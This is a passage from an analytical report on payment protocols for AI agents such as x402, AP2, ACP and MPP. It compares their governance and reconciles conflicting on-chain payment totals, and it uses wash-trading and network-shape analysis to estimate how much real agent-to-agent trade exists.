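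When someone buys through ACP, the shop records the order and the processor records the payment, but there is no public record. Outsiders who want to measure how much people buy through chatbots have to rely on the figures companies choose to publish.

### Stripe's machine payments and the card networks

Stripe also works on payments in which no person goes through a checkout. It built the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) with Tempo, a company that runs a blockchain for payments, and Visa contributed. MPP launched in March 2026. Like x402, it uses the 402 code, and it covers much the same purchases, such as API calls and the output of AI models. As with x402, a person would normally approve spending beforehand by setting a limit on what the software can spend.

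For measurement, the main difference between x402 and MPP is that MPP can settle payments in ordinary currency as well as on a blockchain. Outsiders can look up only the blockchain payments, so if sellers switched from x402 to MPP and took payment in ordinary currency, the public figures could fall while the trade continued.

Visa and Mastercard are adapting their card systems for AI agents. Visa counts its Trusted Agent Protocol among the systems that extend the card networks' identity checks, fraud controls and authorisation to purchases that an agent starts. Mastercard's equivalent is Agent Pay, which has a version called Agent Pay for Machines. An agent's card payments still go through the bank that issued the card, which can refuse them.

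Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to prove what the cardholder wanted. Nishant Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, says that AP2 standardises how a person gives consent and delegates a purchase, while Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence of that consent. Both let people consent before the exact purchase is decided.

The table compares the designs in their typical uses:

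| Protocol | Who approves | What it records | What agents buy | Can outsiders count it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | Usually the owner, in advance, through wallet limits | Accounts, amount, token and time | API calls, data, web pages | Yes, except for payments inside batches |
| AP2, buyer present | The buyer signs the final order | Private mandates and receipts | Goods and services from shops | No, unless the payment itself is public |
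| AP2, buyer absent | The buyer signs limits in advance | The same, plus the limits | Goods and services that meet the limits | No, unless the payment itself is public |
| ACP | The buyer confirms at checkout | The shop's order and the processor's payment | Shop goods found through a chatbot | No |
| MPP | Usually the owner, in advance | A blockchain or private payment record | API calls and AI services | Only the blockchain part |
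| Visa and Mastercard schemes | The cardholder, at the time or in advance | Private card and consent records | Mostly ordinary shop purchases | No |

The rows can overlap. An agent could use an AP2 mandate to authorise an x402 payment, which would leave a private record of the approval and a public record of the payment. Adding up each protocol's reported purchases could count that purchase twice. A blockchain analyst would see an ordinary x402 payment, with no sign that a person had approved it.

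These differences skew the evidence about Critch's story. The public record best covers small digital purchases, which owners have little reason to approve one by one. Purchases of physical goods are more likely to be in private card, bank and company records. So a researcher who looked only at blockchains could overestimate how often people let agents buy without approval, and miss the purchases most relevant to a production web.

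### Who governs the protocols

Coinbase has given x402 to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. The new x402 Foundation began operating there on 14 July 2026 with 40 members, as the Linux Foundation (2026) announced. Seventeen are premier members:

- the card networks American Express, Mastercard and Visa
- the payment companies Adyen, Fiserv, MoonPay and Stripe
- the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, Google and Shopify
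- the cryptocurrency companies and foundations Circle, Coinbase, Monad Foundation, Ripple, Solana Foundation and Stellar Development Foundation

There are also 18 general members, including KakaoPay and Polygon Labs, and five associate members, such as the Cardano Foundation. The Linux Foundation listed Microsoft as a supporter in April, but Microsoft was not among the members in July.

The Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement* sets the membership fees and board seats. A premier member pays $200,000 a year and appoints one member of the governing board. The board has capped premier members at 20 but can raise the cap. General members pay between $25,000 and $75,000, depending on how many people they employ, and share one seat. With 17 premier members, the board has 18 votes.

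The board decides how to spend the money and can set up tests of whether products follow the standard, but it has no say over the protocol's technical direction. Anyone can contribute to the technical work, though large companies may have more influence over it because they can pay engineers to do it. To qualify for premier membership, a company must show a substantial investment in x402, for instance by assigning two full-time technical staff or adding x402 to a product.

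Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, which is best known for passkeys, a replacement for passwords. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that its payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, would develop a standard from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. A separate group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how people can safely delegate tasks to agents and how services can recognise authorised agents.

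OpenAI and Stripe govern ACP as its founding maintainers and say they plan to hand it to a neutral foundation. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now also credits Meta as a creator of the standard. MPP remains a project of Stripe and Tempo. Visa and Mastercard run their own card schemes.

Many of these companies support several designs at once. Stripe helped create ACP and MPP and is a premier member of the x402 Foundation. Visa has its own protocol, contributed to MPP, helps lead the work on AP2 and is an x402 member. For companies this large, $200,000 a year is a small expense to avoid being left out if one of the designs succeeds. The membership list is therefore good evidence that payment companies take agents seriously, but weak evidence that they expect agents to trade heavily with each other.

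The x402 Foundation also could not simply switch the protocol off. Coinbase's facilitator refuses payments that involve sanctioned accounts, but a seller can choose another facilitator or run its own. Circle has more direct power because it can freeze USDC in individual accounts. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value settled through x402 was in USDC, so most of these payments depend on Circle for now, though sellers could switch to another token.

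## Payment totals reported for 2025 and 2026, and why they disagree

Anyone can read x402 payments on a public blockchain, so several companies have counted them. Their estimates of the money moved in a single month of 2026 range from $1.6 million to $2.59 billion. The lowest and highest estimates cover different months, but they are so far apart because the companies counted different things.

Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics company, published its count in October, according to Grigera Naón's *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026). Visa commissioned totals from another data company, Artemis Analytics, which tries to remove wash trading, meaning payments made only to raise the count. Levine compared three totals for the same 30 days in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. He is an investment partner at a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen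 Horowitz. The largest total comes from *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an investigation by Bitquery, which sells blockchain data.

| Source | Period | Blockchains | Payments | Value | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, via Grigera Naón | Mid-2025 to September 2026 | Base | Over 138 million | Not given | x402 payments |
| Visa and Artemis, x402 | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | Mostly Base, Solana and Polygon | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | x402 payments, minus manufactured and test payments |
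| Visa and Artemis, MPP | Mid-March to 21 April 2026 | Not given | About 115,000 | About $25,000 | MPP payments, with the same adjustment |
| x402.org, via Levine | 30 days, early 2026 | Not given | Not given | $24 million | The project's own total |
| Allium, via Levine | The same 30 days | Not given | Not given | About $3 million | x402 payments found on blockchains |
| Artemis, via Levine | The same 30 days | Not given | Not given | $1.6 million | x402 payments, minus manufactured ones |
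| Bitquery | August 2026 | Arbitrum, Base, Ethereum, Optimism, Polygon | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion | Every USDC transfer made with a signed authorisation |

### A count that grew fast and then slowed

Chainalysis found about 1,500 payments on Base by mid-2025 and about 138.5 million by the end of September 2026. The second total is the more exact figure given in *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026). More than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. The most common size was between one and ten cents, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026).

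Chainalysis also found that in late 2025, the median wallet made its first payment 73 days after its first deposit. By the third quarter of 2026, the delay had fallen to 18 minutes, and about two-thirds of new wallets made a payment within an hour. The share of active wallets that received another deposit within 30 days rose from roughly 71% to about 90% in a year. Grigera Naón takes this as a sign that developers are funding continuing work rather than one-off experiments.

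That reading is reasonable, but a wallet that someone set up to manufacture payments would also start spending at once and need regular deposits. And x402 was only a few months old in late 2025, so many of the slow wallets may have held money for some other purpose before their owners tried it. The shorter delay does show that people now set up wallets specifically to make these payments.

Chainalysis's counts suggest that monthly payments have fallen so far, although its head of research, Eric Jardine, told Fortune that "the trend is likely to be exponential". Chainalysis had earlier put the total on Base at about 100 million by the first quarter of 2026, as the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC noted. If that count ran to the end of March, the first 100 million payments took about nine months, or about 11 million a month. The next 38.5 million took six months, or about 6 million a month. Some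 of the slowdown could come from batch settlement. A running total can keep reaching new highs even while monthly activity falls.

### From $24 million to $1.6 million

Bloomberg published the $24 million figure on 7 March, according to MEXC's *a16z and Artemis question hype around AI agent payments* (2026). It came from x402.org, the protocol's own website. In July, LCX, another cryptocurrency exchange, found the same $24 million on the homepage, along with about 75 million payments, still labelled as covering the past 30 days. A 30-day total should change over four months, so the website had probably stopped updating it. The figures may describe a busy month in late 2025, but they are very unlikely to describe the summer of 2026, since Bitquery counted only 18.3 million payments in August, even with a much broader definition.

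Artemis's filter caused the drop from $3 million to $1.6 million. Artemis analyst Lucas Shin flagged wallets that repeatedly paid themselves or sent money round in circles. According to the research firm Four Pillars, Artemis keeps the full method secret so that people can't design payments to get past it. The secrecy makes sense, but it also means outsiders can't check which payments the filter removes.

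Payments on the Polygon blockchain show how hard it is to filter out activity that isn't real. In the last two weeks of January 2026, Artemis classed about 2.2 million payments there as real. Four Pillars examined 2.1 million payments from the same fortnight and found that 30 new wallets had made 92% of them. Nearly every payment was for exactly one cent and went to the same address. The wallets paid at a steady rate day and night until their activity collapsed simultaneously on 1 February. The address belongs to AIsa, a platform through which agents can buy data from the social network X. The wallets could have been collecting data on a schedule, or someone could have been inflating the platform's figures. Four Pillars concluded that blockchain data alone was not enough to determine which.

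Even so, the dollar totals from Artemis agree well with each other. In May 2026 its data showed 2.89 million payments a month averaging 52 cents, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*. That makes about $1.5 million a month, close to the $1.6 million from early in the year. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* puts the adjusted running total at $19 million by mid-July. It had been $15.0 million, so it rose by at least $1.4 million a month. Roughly 4,000 wallets accounted for about 90% of the adjusted spending.

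By one fairly consistent method, the value of x402 trade peaked in November 2025 and was flat through the first half of 2026. The unfiltered figures don't show growth either. Dune, a blockchain data company, counted $3.9 million in one month of autumn 2025 on Ethereum-compatible blockchains, while Allium counted $3 million in early 2026.

The payment counts attributed to Artemis are much harder to reconcile. Visa reported 109.6 million payments when x402 was less than a year old, but at May's rate that many would take more than three years. Either some earlier months were far busier, or the count includes payments whose dollars Artemis left out, although Visa describes all its figures as adjusted. Press reports also differ on the share of payments that Artemis rejects. Four Pillars gives an average of 64% between November and February, with a one-day peak of 90%. Vaughn, a writer for the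 news site Forkast, gives about half. Forkast's *The x402 Foundation Activated a 27-Year-Old Internet Code* gives more than 95% of a total above 200 million, which would leave at most about a tenth as many payments as Visa counted.

### The average payment

Visa describes the average payment on both x402 and MPP as "a fraction of a cent". Its own totals give a different answer:

- x402: $15.0 million ÷ 109.6 million payments ≈ 14 cents
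- MPP: $25,000 ÷ 115,000 payments ≈ 22 cents

The description may refer to the median, the middle payment when payments are sorted by size. A few large payments can pull the mean far above the median. For example, 999 payments of half a cent and one payment of $135 have a median of half a cent and a mean of 14 cents. Bitquery found a median of 0.6 cents on Base in August, while the mean works out to $3.70.

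The median shows that the typical purchase is tiny. The mean is higher because most of the money is in a small number of larger payments, which may have nothing to do with agents buying data.

### How one bridge produced billions

Bitquery counted every completed USDC transfer that used ERC-3009, the signed-authorisation format that x402 relies on. Shops, trading venues, wallet apps and bridges (services that move tokens between blockchains) also use this format.

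| Blockchain, August 2026 | Share of payments | Share of dollars | Median payment | Main use, according to Bitquery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | 1.9% | 90.0% | $25.61 | A bridge |
| Polygon | 44.5% | 5.3% | 1 cent | A trading venue and a stream of one-cent payments |
| Ethereum | 0.3% | 3.4% | $72.16 | Larger transfers between people |
| Base | 53.1% | 1.4% | 0.6 cents | Metered purchases by software, and some shop checkouts |
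| Optimism | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.1 cents | Tiny payments by software |

One bridging contract on Arbitrum received 88% of the $2.59 billion August total. It had 34,577 payers, a median payment of $749 and one payment of $10 million. Without it, the total falls to $317 million, of which $87 million went to the Polygon trading venue. Bitquery says almost none of the money came from AI agents, but people could easily quote the $2.6 billion without that warning.

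The total for Base also depends on the definition. Bitquery counted $35.9 million there in August alone, while Ling and colleagues counted $44.1 million over ten months.

Although the dollars were concentrated in a bridge, most of the payments came from two other sources. On Base, one wallet sent 13.2 million payments to a single address over 52 days, almost three a second, at about 0.7 cents each. On Polygon, 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent went to one address that Four Pillars had examined in January. Bitquery calls both sources loops and attributes 83% of all agent payments to them. That leaves about 2.2 million payments a month, which it considers the true size of agent commerce.

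The Base payments may not be a "loop". The receiving address made only six payments in that time, so the money did not visibly return. One heavy customer paying a single supplier would leave the same record. The investigation also puts the total value of agent payments on Base and Polygon at about $57,000, but the Polygon stream alone comes to that much. The Base wallet adds roughly $92,000 over its 52 days, though the total is still very small.

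Solana doesn't mark these payments in the same way, so Bitquery looked for payments of a cent or less in which someone other than the payer covered the network fee. This test probably picks up a lot of spam and other small transfers, as Bitquery warns. It found 869,392 payments in one August day, a rate of about 26 million a month, whereas Solana's own website claimed just over 35 million x402 payments in total, as MEXC reported. In the one-day sample, 15,070 sponsors covered the fees and no recipient took more than 5.4%, which looks more like a market than Base or Polygon does.

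### What sellers earned

On Base, 54,383 addresses received a payment in August, and the median address received $2.50 over the month. Two in five received less than a dollar. Fewer than 6% of the 80,642 addresses that received a payment in July received another in August.

Busy sellers were much more likely to last:

| Payments received in July | Sellers | Still receiving payments in August |
|---|---|---|
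| 1 to 9 | 79,301 | 4.6% |
| 10 to 99 | 985 | 71.1% |
| 100 to 999 | 261 | 91.6% |
| 1,000 or more | 95 | 96.8% |

Bitquery had Base records for only about the last three weeks of July, so some sellers in the top row may have been busier than they appear. Bitquery interprets the pattern as many abandoned experiments around a core of about 1,300 regular sellers.

Many of the 79,301 addresses may never have sold anything, though. At the median price of 0.6 cents, a seller would need about 400 payments to earn $2.50, and 98% of the July addresses received fewer than ten. The typical address must have received a few larger amounts, which could be transfers between people. The regular sellers are better evidence of a market because they show that some businesses have steady customers, but they don't show whether those customers are agents.

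The small payments also depend on a subsidy. Network fees on Base came to about a fifth of the median payment, and the facilitator's operator paid them. Only one payment processor on Base charged a fee, and it earned $59,295 in August.

### Do the running totals fit together?

If everyone were counting the same payments, a later total should never be lower than an earlier one for the same blockchains. These are the main running totals, in order of date:

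| Counted up to | Payments | Blockchains | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | About 100 million | Base | Chainalysis, via MEXC |
| About March 2026 | About 144 million | Not given | Dune |
| 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million, adjusted | Several | Visa |
| June 2026 | 136.7 million | Base | Ling and colleagues |
| June 2026 | Over 200 million | Not given | Major Matters, via Forkast |
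| Early September 2026 | 198.9 million | Base, Solana, Polygon | Hodge |
| End of September 2026 | 138.5 million | Base | Chainalysis, via Ishtiaque |
| End of September 2026 | Over 165 million | Base, Solana and others | FintecDaily |

The two counts from early 2026 are compatible, since Solana and Polygon could account for the 44 million payments that Chainalysis did not include. The counts for Base disagree after June. Ling and colleagues had counted 136.7 million payments there by then. If Chainalysis's September total is right, Base added fewer than 2 million in the next three months, but Bitquery counted 9.7 million in August alone.

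The wallet that pays three times a second could explain most of this gap, because it would have made nearly 8 million payments in August. Chainalysis may have excluded it or never identified its payments as x402. Dune's *Agentic payments* relies on a list of known facilitators, and a count made this way omits payments through any facilitator not on the list. Bitquery found that 20 wallets funded from a single source relayed nine in ten of the payments on Base. The address publicly labelled as Coinbase's x402 facilitator relayed none, so a company that relied on that label would have missed nearly all the payments.

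The totals for several blockchains also conflict. Hodge counted about 34 million more payments than FintecDaily reported, even though Hodge's count ended earlier. But their dollar totals are close, at $52.7 million and just over $50 million. If the extra payments were for a cent each, they would add only about $340,000. Unfiltered dollar totals are therefore more reliable than payment counts, as long as they exclude bridges and similar transfers.

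Later figures count buyers, so they do not extend the series of payment totals. On 20 November 2026, x402intel's *New on-chain record* (2026) put the number of distinct buyers at 16,000, up from 13,000. In late October, ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* listed 39,843 addresses that had ever paid, about half of them only once. The two trackers may define a buyer differently, and on 28 October ASPERN changed its rules to count only payments it could show were x402. A fall in its chart around that date could come from the new rule alone.

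### How to read a new total

1. Check whether the number is a running total or covers a fixed period. For a running total, subtract the same company's previous one to see how much is new.
2. Find out which blockchains it covers and how the company recognises a payment. A list of facilitators can miss payments, while a search for signed authorisations will include bridges and shops.
3. Look for the largest payer and the largest recipient, and recalculate without them. If most of the total disappears, it describes one or two relationships and not a market.
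4. See whether the company removed manufactured payments, and whether it did so for both the payments and the dollars.
5. Divide the dollars by the payments and compare the result with the median. A large difference means that the typical payment and the bulk of the money need separate explanations.
6. Compare the total with another company's for the same months and blockchains. If they conflict, give more weight to the dollars than to the number of payments.
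7. Look for separate evidence of who the buyers and sellers are and who approved the purchases.

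## How much of the payment count is real trade between agents

An accurate count of payments can include little real trade, because one operator can own both the paying and receiving wallets. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million payments on Base over 280 days, worth $44.1 million, and found that in about 85% of them the money stayed within the payer's own group of wallets.

### Why honest bots look like wash traders

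Investigators learned to spot wash trading on exchanges and in markets for digital collectibles. They look for wallets that trade at regular intervals around the clock, repeat identical amounts, or got their first money from the same source as their trading partners, all of which are rare among ordinary traders.

Honest agents also produce patterns that detection methods treat as signs of fake trade. An agent can work all night, and a service that charges a tenth of a cent per call will receive thousands of identical payments. A company that manages wallets for its customers' agents may fund them all from one account. Some detection methods also look for odd prices in an order book, but x402 payments don't use an order book.

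Ling and colleagues therefore ask where the money ends up. One account can have ordinary reasons to fund a thousand wallets that all buy from one seller, but a real seller has no obvious reason to send its takings back to the account that funded its customers. If it does, the accounts as a group have spent nothing. The researchers traced the transfers that funded the wallets, the x402 payments, and later transfers out of the recipients' accounts.

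This test requires deciding which wallets belong to the same operator. The researchers linked wallets if they shared a funder that dealt almost entirely with one operator's wallets, or if their addresses had a pattern too unlikely to be a coincidence. They did not link wallets through exchanges or bridges, because thousands of unrelated people withdraw money from the same exchange account.

### Three classes of payment

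| Class | What happened | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money went round a group of wallets and none of it left | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | The payer and recipient were in the same linked group, but some money left the group | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The recipient was outside any group linked to the payer | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

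Nearly all the fictitious value, about $23 million, comes from wallets that paid themselves. Three wallets made 98% of these self-payments. They started in mid-November 2025, paid themselves 27 million times, and all stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November.

Some self-payments are innocent. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*, new users often test a wallet by sending money to themselves, and the share who go on to pay someone else rose fourfold in six months. Testing could explain many of the wallets that paid themselves, but it can't explain the three that made 27 million payments.

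Ling and colleagues use these classes to calculate bounds on independent trade. The upper bound is $20,258,746, which is everything they could not show to be fictitious. It includes the internal payments, because an operator might be using the blockchain to keep accounts for real customers. Without the internal payments, the upper bound is $12.8 million. The lower bound is $187,861, the unattributed money paid to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue.

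The upper bound is more than a hundred times the lower bound of $187,861. The lower bound could include payments that a seller in the catalogue made to itself from a wallet the researchers failed to link to it, and it leaves out any real business that never joined the catalogue. It is best read as the amount with the strongest evidence behind it.

The catalogue's 25,163 listings for Base lead to only 811 different accounts. Two of those accounts published more than three-quarters of the listings and earned about $2,234 between them. Of the 811 accounts, 624 had ever received a payment, and half of those had earned less than $4 in total. Only 249 had earned $10 or more.

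The internal class is the easiest to dispute, because it depends on how the researchers grouped the wallets. For the three largest groups, which made 51% of all payments, they had evidence beyond shared funding. In one group, 70% of the wallets made their first payment on the same day. If the wallets in every internal group without such evidence were independent of each other, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments would fall from 85% to 72%.

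The unattributed class may also contain manufactured payments. Seven people labelled a sample of 500 payers as independent, manufactured or unclear, and Ling and colleagues trained models on the clear cases. The models flagged 88% of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. This evidence is weak because the labellers could have mistaken honest bots for fake ones, and the models would have learned the same mistake, so the researchers leave the result out of their bounds.

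### Following the money through one group of wallets

The largest internal group belongs to a payment service called lnpay. One account put in $10,000 and sent either $40 or $50 to each of 337 wallets. Those wallets then made 31,551,433 payments to a single lnpay account, averaging 1.3 cents each, and paid no outside seller. The lnpay account received $415,765 and returned $408,848 of it, or 98.34%, to the account that had funded the wallets.

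A small amount of money produced 23% of all the payments on Base. If the $10,000 was the only money involved, it must have circulated about 42 times to add up to $415,765. Ling and colleagues class the payments as internal rather than fictitious because $6,917 did not return to the funder.

A real business could still be behind them. The title of lnpay's product page is "AIsa Payment Gateway", which suggests a connection to AIsa, the data platform whose Polygon payments Four Pillars could not classify. Suppose customers paid such a platform by card, and it recorded each data request by moving its own money in a circle. The blockchain payments would then be bookkeeping for real requests. Ling and colleagues compare this to a payment processor's internal ledger, whose entries nobody counts as separate merchants adopting the service. They make no claim about what any operator intended.

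Under either explanation, the 31.6 million payments can't be counted as 31.6 million deals between independent parties. But if the bookkeeping explanation is right, an unknown number of real customers are also behind the group, and their payments would appear only in the platform's private records.

### The price of a large count

Ling and colleagues estimate from 39 sampled transactions that the network fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,583, or a quarter of a cent each. A larger sample of 612 transactions, spread across months and facilitators, gave an estimate of $142,996. The facilitators paid these fees, so an operator needed only some working capital and got most of it back. Even if lnpay's operator lost all of the $6,917 that left the circle, it got about 4,600 payments for each dollar lost.

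Services and token promoters can benefit from a high payment count. Public x402 websites rank services by completed payments, and promoters of some cryptocurrency tokens cite payment volume as a reason to buy them. Because the payments are also subsidised, the count mostly reflects how much people want to raise it.

Coinbase began charging its fee of a tenth of a cent per payment on 1 January 2026, and the largest lasting fall in the data, about 684,000 payments a day, starts that day. Such a fall would be expected if free payments had been inflating the count, but several large operators also wound down their wallets that month, and the researchers could not separate the two causes. The fee is too low to stop a determined operator. At that rate, lnpay's payments would have cost about $31,600, which some companies would pay to top a ranking.

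The earlier growth did not come from new buyers either. Between October and December 2025, the number of wallets making payments each month fell from 175,234 to 46,791, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920. The surge in October coincided with the launch of PING, a token people could get by making x402 payments.

### Does the network look like a web?

The firms in Critch's story buy from one another, which gives a payment network a recognisable shape. Checking for that shape is the most direct test of whether a production web is forming. Ling and colleagues mapped a network of 536,690 addresses and 718,668 links, with one link from each payer to each address it paid.

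Reciprocity measures how often a link from A to B comes with a link from B to A. The version they use corrects for chance:

ρ = (r − a) ÷ (1 − a)

Here r is the share of links that have a return link, and a is the share of all possible links that exist. ρ would be 1 if every link had a return link, and 0 if return links were only as common as chance would produce. The researchers found a ρ of 0.025. Because a is only about 0.0000025, ρ is almost the same as r, so roughly one link in 40 had a return link.

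Bipartivity measures how nearly the addresses divide into two groups, with payments only between the groups. A shop and its customers divide perfectly. If shops buy from each other, the division is no longer perfect.

To measure customer overlap among the 40 largest recipients, the researchers took each pair and divided the number of customers they shared by the number who had paid at least one of them. For example, two recipients with 1,000 customers each and 100 in common would have an overlap of 100 ÷ 1,900, or about 5%.

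| Measure | x402 payments on Base | A market of mutual traders |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 0.025 | Well above 0, as many firms would both buy from and sell to each other |
| Bipartivity | 96.4% of the maximum | Clearly lower, because sellers would buy from other sellers |
| Average overlap in customers | 0.36%, with none for the typical pair | Higher, because firms would use several of the same suppliers |
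| Routes that lead from one address through others and back | Almost none | Many |

The payments form star-shaped clusters. Each has one recipient at the centre, surrounded by wallets that pay it and hardly anyone else. The 20 largest clusters contain 93% of the payments.

The near-absence of return routes is better evidence against a production web than reciprocity is, because a loop of any length would create return routes. Reciprocity alone would not be enough to rule one out. Suppose a steelmaker sells to a robot manufacturer, which sells to a mine, which sells ore to the steelmaker. The three firms form a closed loop, but no two of them trade in both directions, so the loop's reciprocity is no higher than chance.

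Roughly 72,000 addresses must have both paid and received, because the numbers of payers and recipients add up to about that many more than the number of addresses. Some of them may only have tested a wallet by paying themselves. The data also contains a group of 94 addresses that each have links to at least 58 others in the group. None of the large recipients is in it, so it probably accounts for little of the volume, but it is the closest thing in the data to a group of mutual traders. A follow-up study could start by finding out who controls those addresses.

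A star-shaped payment network is not evidence of fraud, because honest metered billing produces the same shape, as Ling and colleagues point out. An electricity company, for example, has many customers, and few of them sell it anything. The shape is evidence against a network of agents that buy from and sell to each other, but it can't show whether the payments were for real purchases.

The measures could also miss some two-way trade. The network treats every address separately, but a firm might receive money in one wallet and spend it from another. If two such firms paid each other, their trade would appear as two unrelated one-way payments. Grouping each firm's wallets before measuring reciprocity would reduce this problem.

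### A small market outside the largest stars

More recent data suggest that some ordinary buyers and sellers exist. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues at Circle (2026) collected 66.1 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, made on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. They wanted to build a rating system for sellers that would be expensive to cheat. They removed self-payments but did not look for linked wallets. They also treated any address that both buys and sells as two separate parties, so their data can't be used to measure reciprocity.

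In the 90 days to 21 June, they found 136,646 buyers, but only 3,649 sellers with at least two buyers. Only 3,656 of the buyers (2.7%) paid anyone in the following 30 days. That is close to the roughly 4,000 wallets that The Defiant says account for 90% of x402's adjusted spending, though nobody has shown that they are the same wallets.

Of the buyers who returned, 813 tried a seller that was new to them and already had at least two customers. In 91% of these cases, the new seller shared a customer with a seller the buyer already used. So although the largest recipients have separate customers, some smaller sellers share theirs, as sellers in an ordinary market do. But the 813 buyers spent only $41,331 in 90 days, or about $14,000 a month, and 79 of them accounted for 91% of it.

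*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic about the same kind of data. It counts 11.64 million payments on Base in the 30 days to early August, worth $639,049 in total, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers, and describes this as an "active payment market" with a broad range of sellers. But it does not test for self-payments or linked wallets, and it counts any address that received a payment as a seller. Most of those addresses are unlikely to be working businesses, since Bitquery found that few of the addresses paid in July received anything in August.

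### How many of the buyers are agents?

Even a genuine sale may have an ordinary script as the buyer. Hodge tried to estimate how much of the trade came from agents, starting with $52.7 million of payments on Base, Solana and Polygon between May 2025 and September 2026. He removed three kinds of payment that were unlikely to be normal commerce:

- payments from an address to itself
- bulk payments that came from only one or two payers
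- payments to sellers with fewer than ten different buyers

This left $25.62 million, or about half. Ling and colleagues also rejected about half of the value as fictitious, but the two results are hardly independent, because the same $23 million of self-payments on Base probably accounts for most of both. The filter described by Levine is a better check because it removed nearly half of the value in early 2026, after the three wallets' self-payments had stopped.

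Hodge then applied a permissive and a strict version of his test for agents to the remaining $25.62 million. In both versions, a payer counts as an agent only if its payments vary in size and average less than a dollar.

| Test | Share of the $25.62 million | Value | Average per month over 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.6% | About $154,000 | About $9,600 |
| Permissive | 7.5% | About $1.92 million | About $120,000 |

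Hodge separately puts agents' spending in 2026 at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which is consistent with the strict test's result for all the identifiable agents on three blockchains.

Hodge's strict result of $154,000 is close to the $187,861 lower bound from Ling and colleagues, but it depends on how the buyer behaved, while the lower bound depends on whether the seller was in a catalogue. A script that bought from a listed service could count towards the lower bound and fail Hodge's test. An agent that bought from an unlisted service could pass the test and be left out of the lower bound. The studies support each other only in a general way, since each used a different method to look for clear evidence of real activity and found less than $200,000.

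What people bought also changed. According to Hodge, most of the commerce in late 2025 was speculation, much of it apparently in meme tokens, along with a burst of payments to one AI analysis service. In the first half of 2026, a single payment contract dominated. Payments to AI services returned in the middle of the year, but they came through an intermediary that routes money from agents to sellers.

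Ling and colleagues scored how much each busy payer's activity varied over 24 hours, where 0 means a constant rate. The median score was 0.79 for payers of services in the catalogue, 0.12 for the internal groups and 0.08 for the fictitious class. The payments most likely to be real trade therefore rise and fall over the day. This suggests that people start much of the work, perhaps by giving an agent a task, and that the spending stops when those people stop working.

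That is some evidence for the niche reading, in which agents are mostly a new way for people to buy things. But a production web that no longer needed people would not have to slow down at night, so by this measure its payments would look much like manufactured ones.

### Registered agents and what they earn

Another approach starts with software that its owners publicly call an agent. Xiong and colleagues found 173,473 agents registered under ERC-8004, but only about 12,000 (7%) had a valid file and at least one service.

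Few of these agents seem to earn much. Among agents on Base with at least one payment the researchers could trace, the median had received 70 cents and the average was $16.74. Those figures exclude agents that had received nothing, so the typical registered agent earned even less through payments of this kind.

The registry also lets customers leave reviews, but these are poor evidence of trade. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made a USDC payment in the format that x402 uses. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of reviews had no proof of a payment or a completed task. Xiong and colleagues found that 90.6% of reviewers on Base got their funds from the same original source as other reviewers, which they treat as a sign of coordination.

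Registrations have kept growing quickly. By early August, Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 on 26 blockchains. BNB Smart Chain alone had grown from about 90,000 to 238,000 in less than three months. Registering an agent is cheap and doesn't require a customer, so growth in registrations is no more reliable a sign of trade than growth in payments.

The earnings figures are probably too low, though. When several agents share a wallet, the blockchain doesn't show which one earned the money, so Xiong and colleagues leave those payments out. They also can't trace payments made through escrow, where a third party holds the money until the work is finished.

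Agents may be hiring each other through escrow. Virtuals Protocol, a platform for AI agents, runs a system called the Agent Commerce Protocol (different from the similarly named protocol from OpenAI and Stripe). A client opens a job and pays into a shared account, and an agent receives the money at a separate address once it has done the work. On Base, 669 reviews gave a payment code as proof of an x402 payment, which made them the reviews with the best evidence of a real job. But 668 of those payments had gone into the shared account, so the researchers could not match the jobs to an agent's earnings.

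The amounts could be significant for this market. Virtuals' facilitator handled about 2 million of the payments Ling and colleagues counted, worth $4.3 million, or nearly 10% of the total value. It isn't clear how much of that went through escrow, how many of the clients were agents, or whether the clients and workers were independent. Records from Virtuals showing this would be more useful than another count of x402 payments.

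Most x402 sellers, by contrast, appear to be automated services with posted prices, not agents that decide what to charge. Only 259 of the listings that Ling and colleagues collected offered a payment option that lets the final charge vary, and the accounts behind them had earned at most $1,041. An agent could still change its posted price between requests, but there is little sign that agents often haggle with each other. None of these studies gives a dollar figure for agent-to-agent transactions. Even the $187,861 may be mostly payments from software to services that charge everyone the same price.

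### Trade that these methods would miss

The studies look for small payments to services with many customers, which is what x402's designers expected. Industrial trade would look different. Suppose a robot manufacturer's agent used x402 to buy $50,000 of steel a month from a steelmaker's agent that had no other customers on the blockchain. That would be real trade between agents in a physical good, which is what a production web would need.

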